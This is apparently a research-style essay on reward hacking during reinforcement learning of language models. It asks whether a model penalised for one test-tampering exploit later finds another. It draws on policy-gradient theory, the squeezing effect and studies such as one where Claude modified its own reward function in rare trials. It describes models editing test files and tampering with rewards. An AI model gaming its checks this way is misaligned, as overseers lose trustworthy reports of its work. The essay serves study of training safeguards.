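Another commenter found this combination of abilities bizarre, because an agent that can predict the update can also predict the reward, and should go for the blueberry if it plans ahead. The commenter was willing to bet that EfficientZero, a system that learns a model and plans with it, would do so. A third commenter defended Turner, pointing out that such agents choose by a learned estimate of value, which may not match the reward. Turner also noted that people recognised vices as self-reinforcing long before they knew about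 the brain's reward circuitry.

The blueberry case assumes an agent that protects its current goals, which is a much stronger assumption than the basic argument requires. A coding model could miss exploit B just because it rarely tries that kind of edit. The objection is stronger against this simpler version, because such a model has no goal to protect by avoiding B once it finds it.

Turner restricts his argument to model-free methods, but according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner's restriction doesn't exclude language models, since developers often train them with model-free updates. But a language model has already learned a lot about tests and rewards from text, and it can use this knowledge to plan within an episode.

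Turner's 2022 essay assumed that an agent would form other habits before it had any concept of reward. Language models have that concept before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Turner has conceded part of this objection and now considers direct reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

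As evidence, Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, an Anthropic study in which researchers gradually nudged the company's model Claude towards modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or roughly one in 4,000, which is not much rarer than exploit B in Countdown-Code. This low rate doesn't show what would happen if training then rewarded those few attempts.

A comment on Turner's later post more directly challenges the idea that untried exploits stay untried. The commenter thought that models such as OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task" in some weak sense and will sometimes do strange new things that training never explicitly rewarded. If so, a penalised model might attempt exploit B because it looks like another way to pass. The commenter also thought this tendency was probably confined to certain kinds of coding work. Others disagreed about whether a model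 could come to tamper with the reward itself. One expected this to be very difficult in a production system, while another found it quite natural.

### Bonuses and varied tasks

Designers may themselves keep exploit B alive by encouraging exploration. With an entropy bonus of weight τ, the policy gradient treats each behaviour as if it earned

r(a) − τ · log π(a)

The second term grows as a behaviour becomes rarer. For an exploit used once in 3,000 rollouts and a τ of 0.01, it adds about 0.08 to the reward. That nearly doubles exploit B's advantage of 0.1 over honest solving. However, the update to the logit is still multiplied by π(a), so the bonus helps little once B has almost disappeared. The bonus also favours every other rare behaviour, most of which are useless.

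A policy trained on varied tasks could be more likely to move to a similar exploit. Turner acknowledges that when an agent trains on many different tasks, only one task reinforces a habit specific to it, while all of them could reinforce reasoning about reward. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a reward-seeking motivation as a pattern that favours whatever actions the model believes will lead to high reward. That motivation could survive a penalty on exploit A, because other tasks would keep reinforcing it, and it could then lead the model to B.

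A comment on *Physics of RL*, a post about simple models of how reward-seeking emerges, adds that explicit reasoning about reward may help a model explore. A model could start out bad at this reasoning and still improve faster than one with narrower habits. Turner replies that varied training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities, so reward-seeking is only one of the motivations it might produce. The argument for reward-seeking also assumes that what a model learns in one environment transfers to others. If it doesn't, a model could seek reward in some tasks and remain compliant in the one where designers penalised exploit A.

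## How long training takes to reach a behaviour it rarely tries

According to the convergence theorems, a policy with a separate logit for each action eventually uses exploit B if B has the highest reward. Real runs end after hundreds or thousands of updates, so a penalised model may still be working honestly when training stops. The time needed to switch to B depends mainly on how often the policy initially tries B.

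### A guarantee that shrinks with the best action's probability

For a single choice with separate logits, Mei and colleagues prove a lower limit on the size of the gradient. If a* is the best action, the gradient is at least

π(a*) · (r(a*) − J)

The first factor is the probability of the best action, and the second is how far the policy's expected reward falls below the maximum. A policy that rarely takes the best action can therefore miss a lot of reward and still have almost no gradient. An example in the same paper shows that no better guarantee is possible. Three actions have rewards of 5, 4 and 4, and the policy takes the best one with probability 2ε, where ε is tiny. Its expected reward is nearly 1 below the maximum, but its gradient is no larger than 3ε.

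Mei and colleagues use this limit to derive a rate of convergence. After t updates, the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most a constant divided by c² · t, where c is the lowest probability the best action has at any point in training. This bound shrinks like 1/t, but it is a hundred times larger if c is ten times smaller. If a policy starts by choosing evenly among K actions, c is at least 1/K. That minimum doesn't apply to a model that has spent a long run on exploit A, because its starting probabilities are far from even.

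In the three-action example, c can be well below the best action's starting probability. When exploit B starts at 1% and honest solving at 5%, honest solving takes over early in training and pushes B down. A rough calculation from the update rule puts B's probability below 0.5% before it recovers, which helps explain the wait of more than 7,000 updates. With c that low, the bound, whose constant is 5, guarantees an average reward within 0.05 of the best only after more than four million updates.

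### The length of a plateau

We can calculate the training time directly in a simpler case. Suppose the policy has dropped exploit A and now chooses between honest work, which has an average reward of 0.6, and exploit B, which has a reward of 1. If p is the probability of B, the policy's average reward is 0.6 + 0.4p. Subtracting this from each option's reward gives an advantage of 0.4(1 − p) for B and −0.4p for honest work.

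Multiplying each advantage by the action's probability gives the movement of its logit. B's logit rises at a rate of 0.4p(1 − p) and the logit for honest work falls at the same rate, so the difference between them grows at 0.8p(1 − p). In a softmax policy with two actions, p changes at p(1 − p) times the rate of that difference, so

dp/dt = 0.8p²(1 − p)² ≈ 0.8p² while p is small

Time here is the number of updates multiplied by the step size. One factor of p comes from how rarely the policy samples B. The other comes from the softmax, since a given change in a logit barely changes a probability that is already small.

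If B starts at probability p₀, its probability at time t is approximately p₀ / (1 − 0.8p₀t), and B takes over at about t = 1.25/p₀. That is 1,250 time units if p₀ is one in a thousand and 1.25 million if it is one in a million. At Mei and colleagues' step size of 0.4, 1,250 units correspond to 3,125 updates.

The rise in B is hard to detect early. If B starts at 0.1%, it has only doubled to 0.2% after half the wait and is still at about 1% after nine tenths of it. Most of the change comes in the last few per cent of the wait. An observer who stopped the run at 1,000 time units would see a policy that solved problems honestly in 99.5% of rollouts and had hardly changed since the start.

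The wait also depends on the gap between the reward for B and the reward for honest work. In general, the wait is 1 / (2 · gap · p₀). If the reward for honest work is 0.9 instead of 0.6, the gap falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and the wait becomes four times as long. A model that keeps getting better at the real task after a penalty will therefore take longer to move to B.

Much of this delay comes from the plain update rule. Under natural policy gradient with exact advantages, B would take about 17 time units to reach half of all rollouts if it started at one in a thousand, and about 35 if it started at one in a million.

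### Whether the run samples the behaviour at all

The plateau equation uses exact gradients, which give even a one-in-a-million behaviour its small share of credit. In a real run, the behaviour gets credit only if a rollout contains it. If each rollout contains B with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A run of 400 updates with 256 rollouts each has 102,400 rollouts. If B's probability stays at one in 100,000 per rollout, B occurs at least once in about 64% of such runs. At one in a million, it occurs at least once in about 10%.

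| Starting probability of B | Time units to escape with exact gradients | Rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing B | Chance of seeing B in 102,400 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,250 | 3,000 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 125,000 | 300,000 | 64% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.25 million | 3 million | 10% |

Trying B once also does little to make the policy adopt it. In the two-action example, with batches of 256 and a step size of 1, one rollout that uses B raises B's probability by about 0.3% of its current value. Doubling that probability would take about 220 such rollouts.

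Language-model training can give a rare success more weight. GRPO, a common policy gradient method for language models, samples a group of rollouts for each problem, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one rollout in a group of 16 earns 1 and the rest earn 0, its advantage is about 3.9. If all 16 pass, every advantage is zero. A first use of exploit B therefore has a large effect on training if honest attempts at that problem fail, but no effect if they always succeed.

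### Waits that build on one another

All this concerns a single choice. In tasks with many steps, one delay can cause the next. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* constructs a problem in which the number of updates grows even faster than exponentially with the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter. The lower bound is

(1/η) · |S|^(2^(k/(1−γ)))

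Here η is the step size, |S| is the number of states, k is a positive constant, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), appears in an exponent of an exponent.

The bound holds even under conditions that seem favourable, with exact gradients, training that starts equally often in every state, an initial policy that chooses evenly among its actions, and at most three actions per state. Training is slow because the states form a chain with delayed rewards. The right action in a later state pays off only once the policy has learned what to do in earlier ones, and until then training can make that action less likely.

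In the construction, the number of updates each main state in the chain takes is at least about the 1.5th power of the number taken by the main state two places before it. If one state took 1,000 updates, the state two places later would take about 32,000, the state two places after that 5.6 million, and the state two places after that 13 billion. Natural policy gradient avoids this growth, and the number of updates it takes doesn't depend on the number of states.

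This is a worst case built for a proof, and nobody has shown that coding tasks resemble it. Exploit B in Countdown-Code takes only a couple of steps, so the result matters less there than for an exploit that needs several edits, all of which must be in place before any of them helps.

### When every rollout scores zero

If a language model never succeeds at a task, all its rollouts earn zero reward, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several ways to overcome this problem. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a list of connections in a star-shaped network and asked for the path from the centre to one of the tips. In the hard version, the star had ten branches of ten nodes each, and the model never found the right path.

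Four training methods left the success rate at zero. The first was a plain policy gradient method. The second scored each reasoning step by how much it raised the success rate of further rollouts, but no rollouts succeeded, so it provided no signal. The third scored steps by the success of a second, stronger model. Prakash and Buvanesh trained two such models, which could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard problems, so many steps received a signal. The model being trained still failed, and often filled its answers with repeated characters or words. The fourth method rewarded getting at least one correct answer in several attempts, to encourage variety, but training became unstable.

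All four methods worked on small star graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time. They could improve an ability the model already had but could not produce a first success.

When half the training problems were easier ones with five branches of five nodes, plain training went on to solve the hard version too. Other easy problems didn't help. With two branches, the model learned to check two branches and stop, and with branches of only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. In both cases it solved the easy half and none of the hard half. A mixture of all four kinds of problem worked, so designers don't need to know in advance which ones will help. The experiments used one model and one kind of puzzle, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open how far the results extend to mathematics or programming.

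Partial credit can also help a model learn a behaviour it rarely tries. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs in an invented language for sorting robots. On one family of problems, it had no successes in 128 attempts per problem, and plain GRPO made no progress. The researchers then rewarded the share of test cases a program passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 updates, with the model almost never passing every test, but its rollouts no longer all scored zero. When the researchers switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more updates and then jumped to nearly 100%.

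That long flat stretch and sudden rise resemble the plateau curve, although a network with shared parameters may not follow the same equation. On a harder family of problems, though, partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and the model never produced a complete solution.

The barrier is different for a penalised model, which usually earns some reward for honest work and so keeps changing. Its updates carry no information about an exploit it never tries. But they could still make it more likely to try the exploit, much as training on five-branch stars helped with ten-branch ones. A model that learns to tamper in easy tasks might start tampering in tasks where it never had.

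### Amplifying old behaviour or adding new

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a language model new behaviour or only amplifies what the starting model sometimes does. If it only amplifies, designers could list the exploits that training could reach by sampling the model many times beforehand. That list would be incomplete if training can also produce new behaviour.

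Both sides measure pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability q per attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Pass@1 is therefore ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large k also counts problems the model solves only rarely.

The main evidence for amplification comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its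 trained version. In one of the researchers' own training runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the starting models' scores, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems. In one set, a starting model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. The starting model also gave high probability to a sample of the trained model's answers. They conclude that current methods make good answers more frequent without adding new kinds of reasoning, but leave open whether much larger runs would do more.

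*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 school mathematics problems that a model answered correctly only after training. The starting model solved all of them when given 64 attempts at each. However, about 24% of its individual attempts were correct, so these answers were far more common than a one-in-3,000 exploit. In another experiment in the same paper, accuracy rose from 30% to 41% when training continued for 2,000 updates after an apparent plateau.

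Evidence for the other side comes from longer runs and harder tests. ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA project, trained a small model for thousands of updates. According to Sun and colleagues, this extended the model's abilities on tasks it had done poorly before training, such as puzzles about shapes made of letters. Their own model went from no successes in 128 attempts per robot-sorting problem to solving the whole family of problems.

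In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small network from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols by fixed rules, which let them check every step. They then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right single symbol. Solving the harder problems one rule at a time would have exceeded the length limit, so the network had to combine steps. Before the reward training, it solved none of 32 problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterwards, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

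The combined steps began to spread after about 5,000 updates and overtook single steps only after about 12,500, so a study that stopped at 3,000 would have missed them. Networks whose earlier training included the same share of simplifying steps, but seldom several in a row, did not reliably learn to combine them.

A similar experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on logic-circuit problems. The trained model was tested on 40 problems at each of four over-length difficulty levels, and solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts. Before training, the model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. The trained model also applied one kind of shortcut correctly in seven of nine circuits, although no example had shown it and no training problem had required it.

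The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A behaviour that never appears in 1,024 attempts can still appear in training, because a training run samples far more attempts. Across the 32 hardest string problems, zero successes in 32,768 attempts are consistent with an average success rate of up to about one in 11,000. Reinforcement learning could find and amplify a behaviour that rare, and it would look new because pass@1024 had missed it. The step-by-step record is therefore stronger evidence than the pass@k scores, since it shows the network strengthening single steps before joining them.

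Abdulsalam and colleagues accept that training cannot build on a behaviour with zero probability, and say the starting model supplies the parts that training combines. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise attributes the limit of ordinary training to problems with no correct rollouts, and argues that a suitable sequence of tasks can move that limit. The remaining dispute is mostly about how often long runs combine such parts into something useful.

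Sampling the starting model therefore gives a useful but incomplete list of exploits. Exploit B in Countdown-Code already occurs about once in 3,000 answers, so amplification alone could make it common. An exploit that needs several edits might be absent from any sample of practical size, even though the model already makes each edit separately for ordinary reasons.

The string-rewriting task also allowed cheating, because the reward checked only the format and the final symbol. An answer with invalid steps could still earn the reward. GRPO kept invalid steps rare because they were more common in failed attempts than in successful attempts at the same problem. A reliable exploit would be more common in successful attempts, so GRPO would reinforce it.

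### Shortening the wait

An entropy bonus raises the effective reward for rare behaviours, but it shortens an existing plateau only moderately. In the two-action example, when B starts with a probability of one in a thousand, a bonus weight of 0.01 cuts the wait from 1,250 time units to about 1,090, and a weight of 0.1 cuts it to about 500. If B starts at one in a million, the wait is still about 300,000 time units with the larger weight.

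A policy that initially gives an action a very low probability improves slowly at first, even with an entropy bonus. Mei and colleagues prove that the bonus makes the remaining error shrink exponentially instead of like 1/t, but the rate depends on the smallest action probability.

An entropy bonus has more effect if it is applied before B becomes rare. For a single choice, the best policy under a bonus of weight τ gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r(a)/τ), so actions with equal rewards are equally likely. In Countdown-Code, exploits A and B both earn the full reward before any penalty. If training reached that optimum, the model would use them equally often and could switch to B as soon as designers penalised A. In practice, bonuses are usually too weak, and runs too short, to reach it.

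The bonus also keeps a policy from learning to always take the best action. Mei and colleagues suggest using it for a first stage and then switching it off. In theory, the length of that stage grows like exp(1/τ), so it is very long when the bonus is weak.

Larger groups of rollouts are more likely to contain B. If the policy tries B once in 3,000 rollouts, a group of 16 contains it about 0.5% of the time and a group of 512 about 16%. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the increase from 16 to 512 on the ProRL model, which had stopped improving after 3,000 updates with 16 rollouts per problem. Further training with 16 rollouts made the model worse, but with 512 its mathematics scores rose again.

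Their analysis suggests that using more rollouts has another benefit. When a batch contains more reward than punishment, the update can lower the probability of correct answers that the batch missed. The expected size of this effect for an answer of probability p depends on p²(1 − p)ᴺ, which shrinks as the number of rollouts N grows. In simulations with 10,000 correct actions among 128,000, small batches made some correct actions less likely, and very large ones did not. An exploit that the grader accepts counts as a correct action in this analysis, so it benefits in the same way.

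Other experiments found smaller gains. Yue and colleagues raised the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 and saw a slight improvement in pass@k, but the starting model still overtook the trained one. In *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026), going from 1 to 64 rollouts raised test accuracy by 4 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. *Rethinking Reinforcement fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) found that using four rollouts per round instead of one cut the number of rounds from about 200 to 100, so the total number of rollouts doubled. Accuracy on new problems did not improve. These studies measured average accuracy, which could change little even if a larger batch turned up one rare and valuable behaviour.

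### Unreached and unreachable

When a model never uses an exploit that its environment leaves open, the result applies only to one starting point, one set of tasks and a limited number of rollouts and updates. If none of 102,400 rollouts contains exploit B, its average rate during the run was probably below one in 34,000 (95% confidence). The rate could still be one in 100,000, in which case B would probably appear in a run three times as long. Repeating the run also makes B more likely to appear. If its rate is one in a million, B has a 10% chance of appearing in a single run and a 64% chance of appearing in at least one of ten.

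Several of the experiments above would have supported the wrong conclusion if they had ended earlier or tried only one set-up. The robot-sorting model stayed below 1% for about 450 updates before it succeeded. The ProRL model seemed to have stopped improving at 3,000 updates until it received more rollouts. Four training methods failed on the star puzzles, which became solvable once the data included easier ones. Designers who read a flat curve as proof of lasting compliance could make the same mistake, especially if they later extend the run, add tasks or increase the number of rollouts.

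Designers can call an exploit unreachable only if their reason doesn't depend on how long training lasts. Mei and colleagues give a formal example with several separate choices, one of which never comes up in training. The gradient for that choice is zero, so the policy never improves there, however long the run. In a coding environment, write-protecting the test file would have a similar effect on exploit A, provided the protection holds. With a penalty, the model can still edit the file but gets less reward for it.

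## Which behaviours gain when one is penalised

When a penalty makes exploit A less likely, the probability it loses goes to other behaviours, mostly to those that are already common. This changes how often the policy tries exploit B, and therefore how soon it finds B.

### One penalised update

Suppose the policy samples a behaviour a, and a penalty brings its reward below the policy's average. The advantage is then negative, and the update moves every logit in the direction that lowers the logarithm of π(a). Under the softmax function, raising a's own logit increases this logarithm at a rate of 1 − π(a), while raising the logit of any other behaviour v decreases it at a rate of π(v). Write s for the step size multiplied by the size of the negative advantage. One update then makes two kinds of change:

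logit of a: falls by s · (1 − π(a))

logit of every other behaviour v: rises by s · π(v)

The logit of a behaviour with 30% probability therefore rises thirty times as much as the logit of one with 1% probability.

For example, a policy might use exploit A in 60% of rollouts, solve the task honestly in 30%, delete the tests in 9% and use exploit B in 1%. The table shows the effect of penalising one rollout with s set to 1, a much larger step than in real training.

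| Behaviour | Before | After a penalty on exploit A | After a penalty on test deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit A | 60% | 43.9% | 70.8% |
| Honest solving | 30% | 44.2% | 26.2% |
| Deleting the tests | 9% | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| Exploit B | 1% | 1.1% | 0.7% |

Penalising exploit A lowers its probability by 16 percentage points and raises that of honest solving by 14. Exploit B gains only 0.1 points. Penalising test deletion lowers its probability by about 7 points, but exploit A gains 11 because honest solving and exploit B also lose probability. So a penalty on a rare exploit can strengthen a dominant one. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, calls this concentration of probability the squeezing effect.

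The squeeze happens because the update also changes the other logits. If it lowered only the logit for test deletion, the other three behaviours would all grow by the same factor, and exploit A would reach 63% instead of 71%.

For small updates, a behaviour gains if its probability plus that of the penalised behaviour exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities, which is 0.458 in the example. When test deletion is penalised, a behaviour needs a probability above 0.368 to gain, and only exploit A meets that threshold. Penalising the most common behaviour makes every other behaviour gain at first, because the sum of squares is never larger than the highest probability.

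Exploit B's small gain doesn't last if the penalties continue. After three penalty updates in a row on exploit A, the policy solves the task honestly with probability 83% and uses exploit B with probability 0.7%, which is lower than at the start.

### The average over many rollouts

A penalty applies only when the policy samples the penalised behaviour, so looking at a single update overstates the effect of penalising a rare behaviour. On average, a penalty of size c on behaviour a raises the logit of another behaviour v in proportion to c · π(a) · π(v). The policy deletes tests in 9% of rollouts, so penalising test deletion has only 9% of the effect per rollout that the table suggests. The effect weakens further as the policy stops deleting tests.

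The average also includes the rewards for everything else the policy does. Suppose exploit A has probability 0.3 and now earns −1, honest work has probability 0.699 and earns 0.6, and exploit B has probability 0.001 and earns 1. The average reward is about 0.12. The upward push on a behaviour's logit is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.335 for honest work and 0.00088 for B. The push on honest work is about 380 times as large, and about 70% of it comes from the penalised rollouts.

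With a step size of 1, this update raises honest work from 70% to 82% and cuts exploit A from 30% to 18%. Exploit B has the highest reward but loses about a sixth of its probability, which lengthens its plateau.

Squeezing can be stronger when training uses a fixed set of bad examples. For example, direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which developers often collect in advance, so it can keep penalising answers that the model almost never gives. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a paper on models that handle both images and text, traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that still produce large, noisy gradients although the model has little left to learn from them. Training against a stored list of exploits carries a similar risk. In the example above, one penalised copy of exploit B would raise exploit A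 from 60% to 68%.

A single update may also be a poor guide to a whole run. According to *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), one penalty shifts probability towards whatever the policy currently favours, but what it favours need not stay the same over the run. The policy changes after each update, and rewards for successful rollouts can alter or reverse the shift.

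### Three meanings of "nearest"

Arbital's "nearest unblocked strategy" is the one most similar in form to the blocked one. A planner would switch to the option with the next-highest reward. Policy gradients mostly reinforce whichever remaining behaviour is already most probable, as long as its reward is above average.

The behaviour most similar to a penalised exploit can differ from the one the penalty initially favours. In Countdown-Code, exploit B is the closest to exploit A in both form and reward. But about 15% of the larger model's answers did not cheat, making them some 450 times as common as its uses of exploit B, so a penalty on exploit A would initially favour non-cheating answers.

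The mathematics supports the third meaning. The formula for a single update doesn't include the similarity between two behaviours or the rewards of behaviours the policy didn't sample. The formula for the average update does include those rewards, but multiplies each one by the probability of the behaviour.

Similarity can still matter indirectly, because a language model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A penalty on a rollout lowers the probability of each token in it, given the preceding text. When the model is deciding whether to tamper, the main alternative is to start solving the problem, but once it has decided to tamper, the likely alternatives are other ways of tampering, so penalising the later tokens can shift probability to similar exploits.

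Under the formula, a penalty lowers the logit of a sampled token by s · (1 − π), so a nearly certain choice hardly changes. In Countdown-Code, the larger model almost always used exploit A when it cheated, but its decision to cheat was less certain. If these are two separate choices, penalising A would mainly shift the decision to cheat towards honest work.

If exploit B instead made up 30% of the cheating, one penalised use of A with s set to 1 would raise B from about 26% to 35% of all rollouts and honest work from 15% to 19%. Substitution is therefore more likely when the model already alternates between similar exploits.

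Earlier training helps determine which alternatives are likely. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* that when several continuations share most of the probability, penalising one mainly raises the probability of the others. They had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write up to 64 solutions to each of about 7,000 school mathematics problems, using different problem-solving approaches, and trained it on the correct ones before reinforcement learning. This raised pass@64 by 2.3% to 6.6%, depending on the benchmark, compared with reinforcement learning alone. The result fits their argument but doesn't isolate the effect of the penalties, because the reinforcement learning also rewarded correct answers.

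### Training on penalties alone

A more direct test is to train on penalties alone. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. In one version the model learned only from its right answers, and in another only from its wrong ones. The table shows how the models did on new problems from the same dataset.

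| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Rewards only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Penalties only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| GRPO (both) | 76.3% | 95.5% |

Training only with penalties for wrong answers raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, almost as much as GRPO. Zhu and colleagues explain this with a version of the update formula above. If the right answer is 7 and the model writes 6, the penalty raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so 7 gains most if it was the most likely alternative. Their formula has an extra factor, the probability of the sampled token, because they differentiate the probability rather than its logarithm. This changes the size of the update but not each other token's share of it.

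Penalties also preserved more variety than rewards. Rewarding a sampled answer lowers the probability of all the alternatives, including other correct answers, which helps explain why pass@256 fell when training used rewards alone.

In a second experiment, penalties brought out an ability that the model normally used only in another mode. Qwen3-4B can answer with or without long reasoning, and Zhu and colleagues trained it in its non-reasoning mode. Penalties alone raised its accuracy to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it achieved in the reasoning mode before this training, while rewards alone did not improve it. A penalty might likewise bring back an exploit that a model had learned earlier and stopped using, provided the model was still fairly likely to produce it.

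These results depend on the model's other likely answers being good ones. The same group also tried keeping the full penalty while cutting the reward for right answers to a tenth. On the mathematics problems this matched or beat GRPO, with 76.6% at pass@1 and 96.7% at pass@256. But Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, applied this method to logic puzzles that their starting model solved only 3.1% of the time. Accuracy fell to 0.8%, while GRPO reached 34.0%. Accuracy probably fell because most alternatives to a wrong answer were also wrong. A penalty on an exploit could fail in the same way on tasks that the model can rarely solve honestly.

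Training on penalties alone also became unstable. Zhu and colleagues found that performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates, but not when they included a small reward for right answers.

### Changing how penalties apply

To limit squeezing, several groups have changed how training applies penalties. Peng and colleagues first measured how the probabilities of a model's top-ranked tokens changed during training. Under GRPO, the model sampled its first-choice token more and more often, while the probabilities of lower-ranked tokens shrank. Training with rewards alone made this concentration worse. Training with penalties alone slowed it but did not stop it, as the squeezing effect would predict.

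One method penalises a token in a wrong answer more heavily if it was the model's first choice. In right answers, it shares part of the reward among the few most likely tokens. Both changes apply only where the model is fairly uncertain about the next token. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with this method averaged 43.4% at pass@1 and 80.5% at pass@256, compared with 41.7% and 76.1% under GRPO.

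A small example in the same paper compares Peng and colleagues' method with an entropy bonus. The policy chooses from four actions three times in a row, and six of the possible sequences earn a reward. GRPO converged on one of the six. Adding an entropy bonus recovered all six, but more than half of the policy's attempts then failed because the bonus also favoured useless actions. Their method kept all six and always earned the reward.

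Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, instead reduce penalties at points where the model is uncertain, to protect alternatives that might work, and increase them at confident points. They based this on a test in which they cut off wrong answers by Qwen3-8B-Base at either confident or uncertain points and sampled 64 new continuations from each. Continuations from uncertain points reached the right answer 16% of the time, compared with 3% from confident ones.

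With this method, a smaller base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, averaged 20.2% accuracy on a 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 12.5% under GRPO. The gains were smaller for models that had already learned to reason at length, such as Qwen3-4B, which scored 73.5% on the same contest with the new method and 70.6% with GRPO.

When the model is uncertain and makes its first choice in a failed attempt, Peng and colleagues increase the penalty, while Yeo and colleagues reduce it. The four-behaviour example gives some support to each approach. Penalising exploit A makes the policy more varied overall, but it makes the split among the other three behaviours less even. Among those three, honest solving's share rises from 75% to 79%, and exploit B's falls from 2.5% to 2.0%.

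Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, leave the penalties as they are and try to undo the squeezing afterwards. They alternate GRPO with short stages in which the model imitates some of its own rollouts, favouring those it was unlikely to produce. In one set-up, pass@128 on a university mathematics contest rose from 53% under GRPO to 63%, but in another, with a larger model and a different contest, it fell from 73% to 63%. Each contest has about 30 problems, so ten percentage points is only about three problems.

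A method that preserves alternative solutions can also preserve alternative exploits, so designers who want a penalised policy to stay compliant may not want all this variety. Peng and colleagues' method does not directly help a behaviour whose opening token is outside the model's top few choices, so it may do little for a very rare exploit. Huo and colleagues' imitation stages could bring back even exploit A, because the rollouts they copy include failed ones.

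### Behaviours that share parameters

So far, each behaviour or token has had its own logit. For behaviours that share parameters, Ren describes the effect of one update with a formula that holds when the update is small:

change in a response's log-probability ≈ step size × normalisation × similarity × gap

The gap is the target change in the logits of the response being trained on. For a penalised behaviour, this is the pair of changes derived above. The similarity measures how much the two responses depend on the same parameters in the same way, and the normalisation keeps the probabilities summing to one. If every behaviour has its own logit, the similarity between different behaviours is zero, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

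Even a slight similarity to the penalised exploit can outweigh the redistribution for a rare exploit. In the policy with probabilities of 0.3 for exploit A, 0.699 for honest work and 0.001 for exploit B, one penalised use of A, with s set to 1, lowers A's logit by 0.7 and raises B's by 0.001. If the similarity between A and B is 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical, half of A's fall also passes to B, so B's logit drops by about 0.35 overall. B's logit falls at any similarity above about 0.0014.

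This works against the nearest unblocked strategy argument, because the penalty would suppress the most similar exploits most strongly. Exploits that resemble honest work would gain, since rewarding honest work would reinforce them too. Special-casing the test inputs could be one of these, because the model writes it into the solution file like ordinary code. But the formula uses similarity inside the network, which may not match human judgements of similarity. Designers would have to measure the similarity inside the network to know which exploits a penalty suppresses.

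Ren's experiments show that similarity to a trained answer can raise a response's probability while normalisation lowers it. He trained several small language models, of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, to imitate 5,000 preferred answers, and tracked the probabilities of other responses to 500 of the prompts during training. The trained answers became steadily more likely. Rephrased versions also became more likely at first but later became less likely, while scrambled, ungrammatical text became less likely throughout.

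Ren's explanation is that similarity to the training answer makes its rephrasings more likely, while normalisation makes every other response less likely. As the model masters the training answer, the similarity effect weakens and normalisation comes to dominate. Under a penalty both effects reverse, so responses similar to the penalised one should become less likely along with it, while normalisation makes the rest more likely. His experiments with imitation don't test this prediction directly.

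In Countdown-Code, the larger model ended up using exploit A often and exploit B very rarely, so the rise in A didn't increase B for long, if at all. The two exploits may therefore be only weakly similar, in which case penalising A would also do little to suppress B. But B could also have risen early and then fallen, like Ren's rephrasings, so only measurements during training could settle how similar the exploits are.

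Shared parameters can also spread a penalty to useful behaviour. Right and wrong answers to the same problem often contain many of the same steps, so penalising the wrong answer makes those steps less probable too. Ren's thesis includes a method for GRPO that identifies the tokens in wrong answers whose penalties most reduce the probability of right answers. Reducing those penalties improved average mathematics scores for several Qwen2.5 models.

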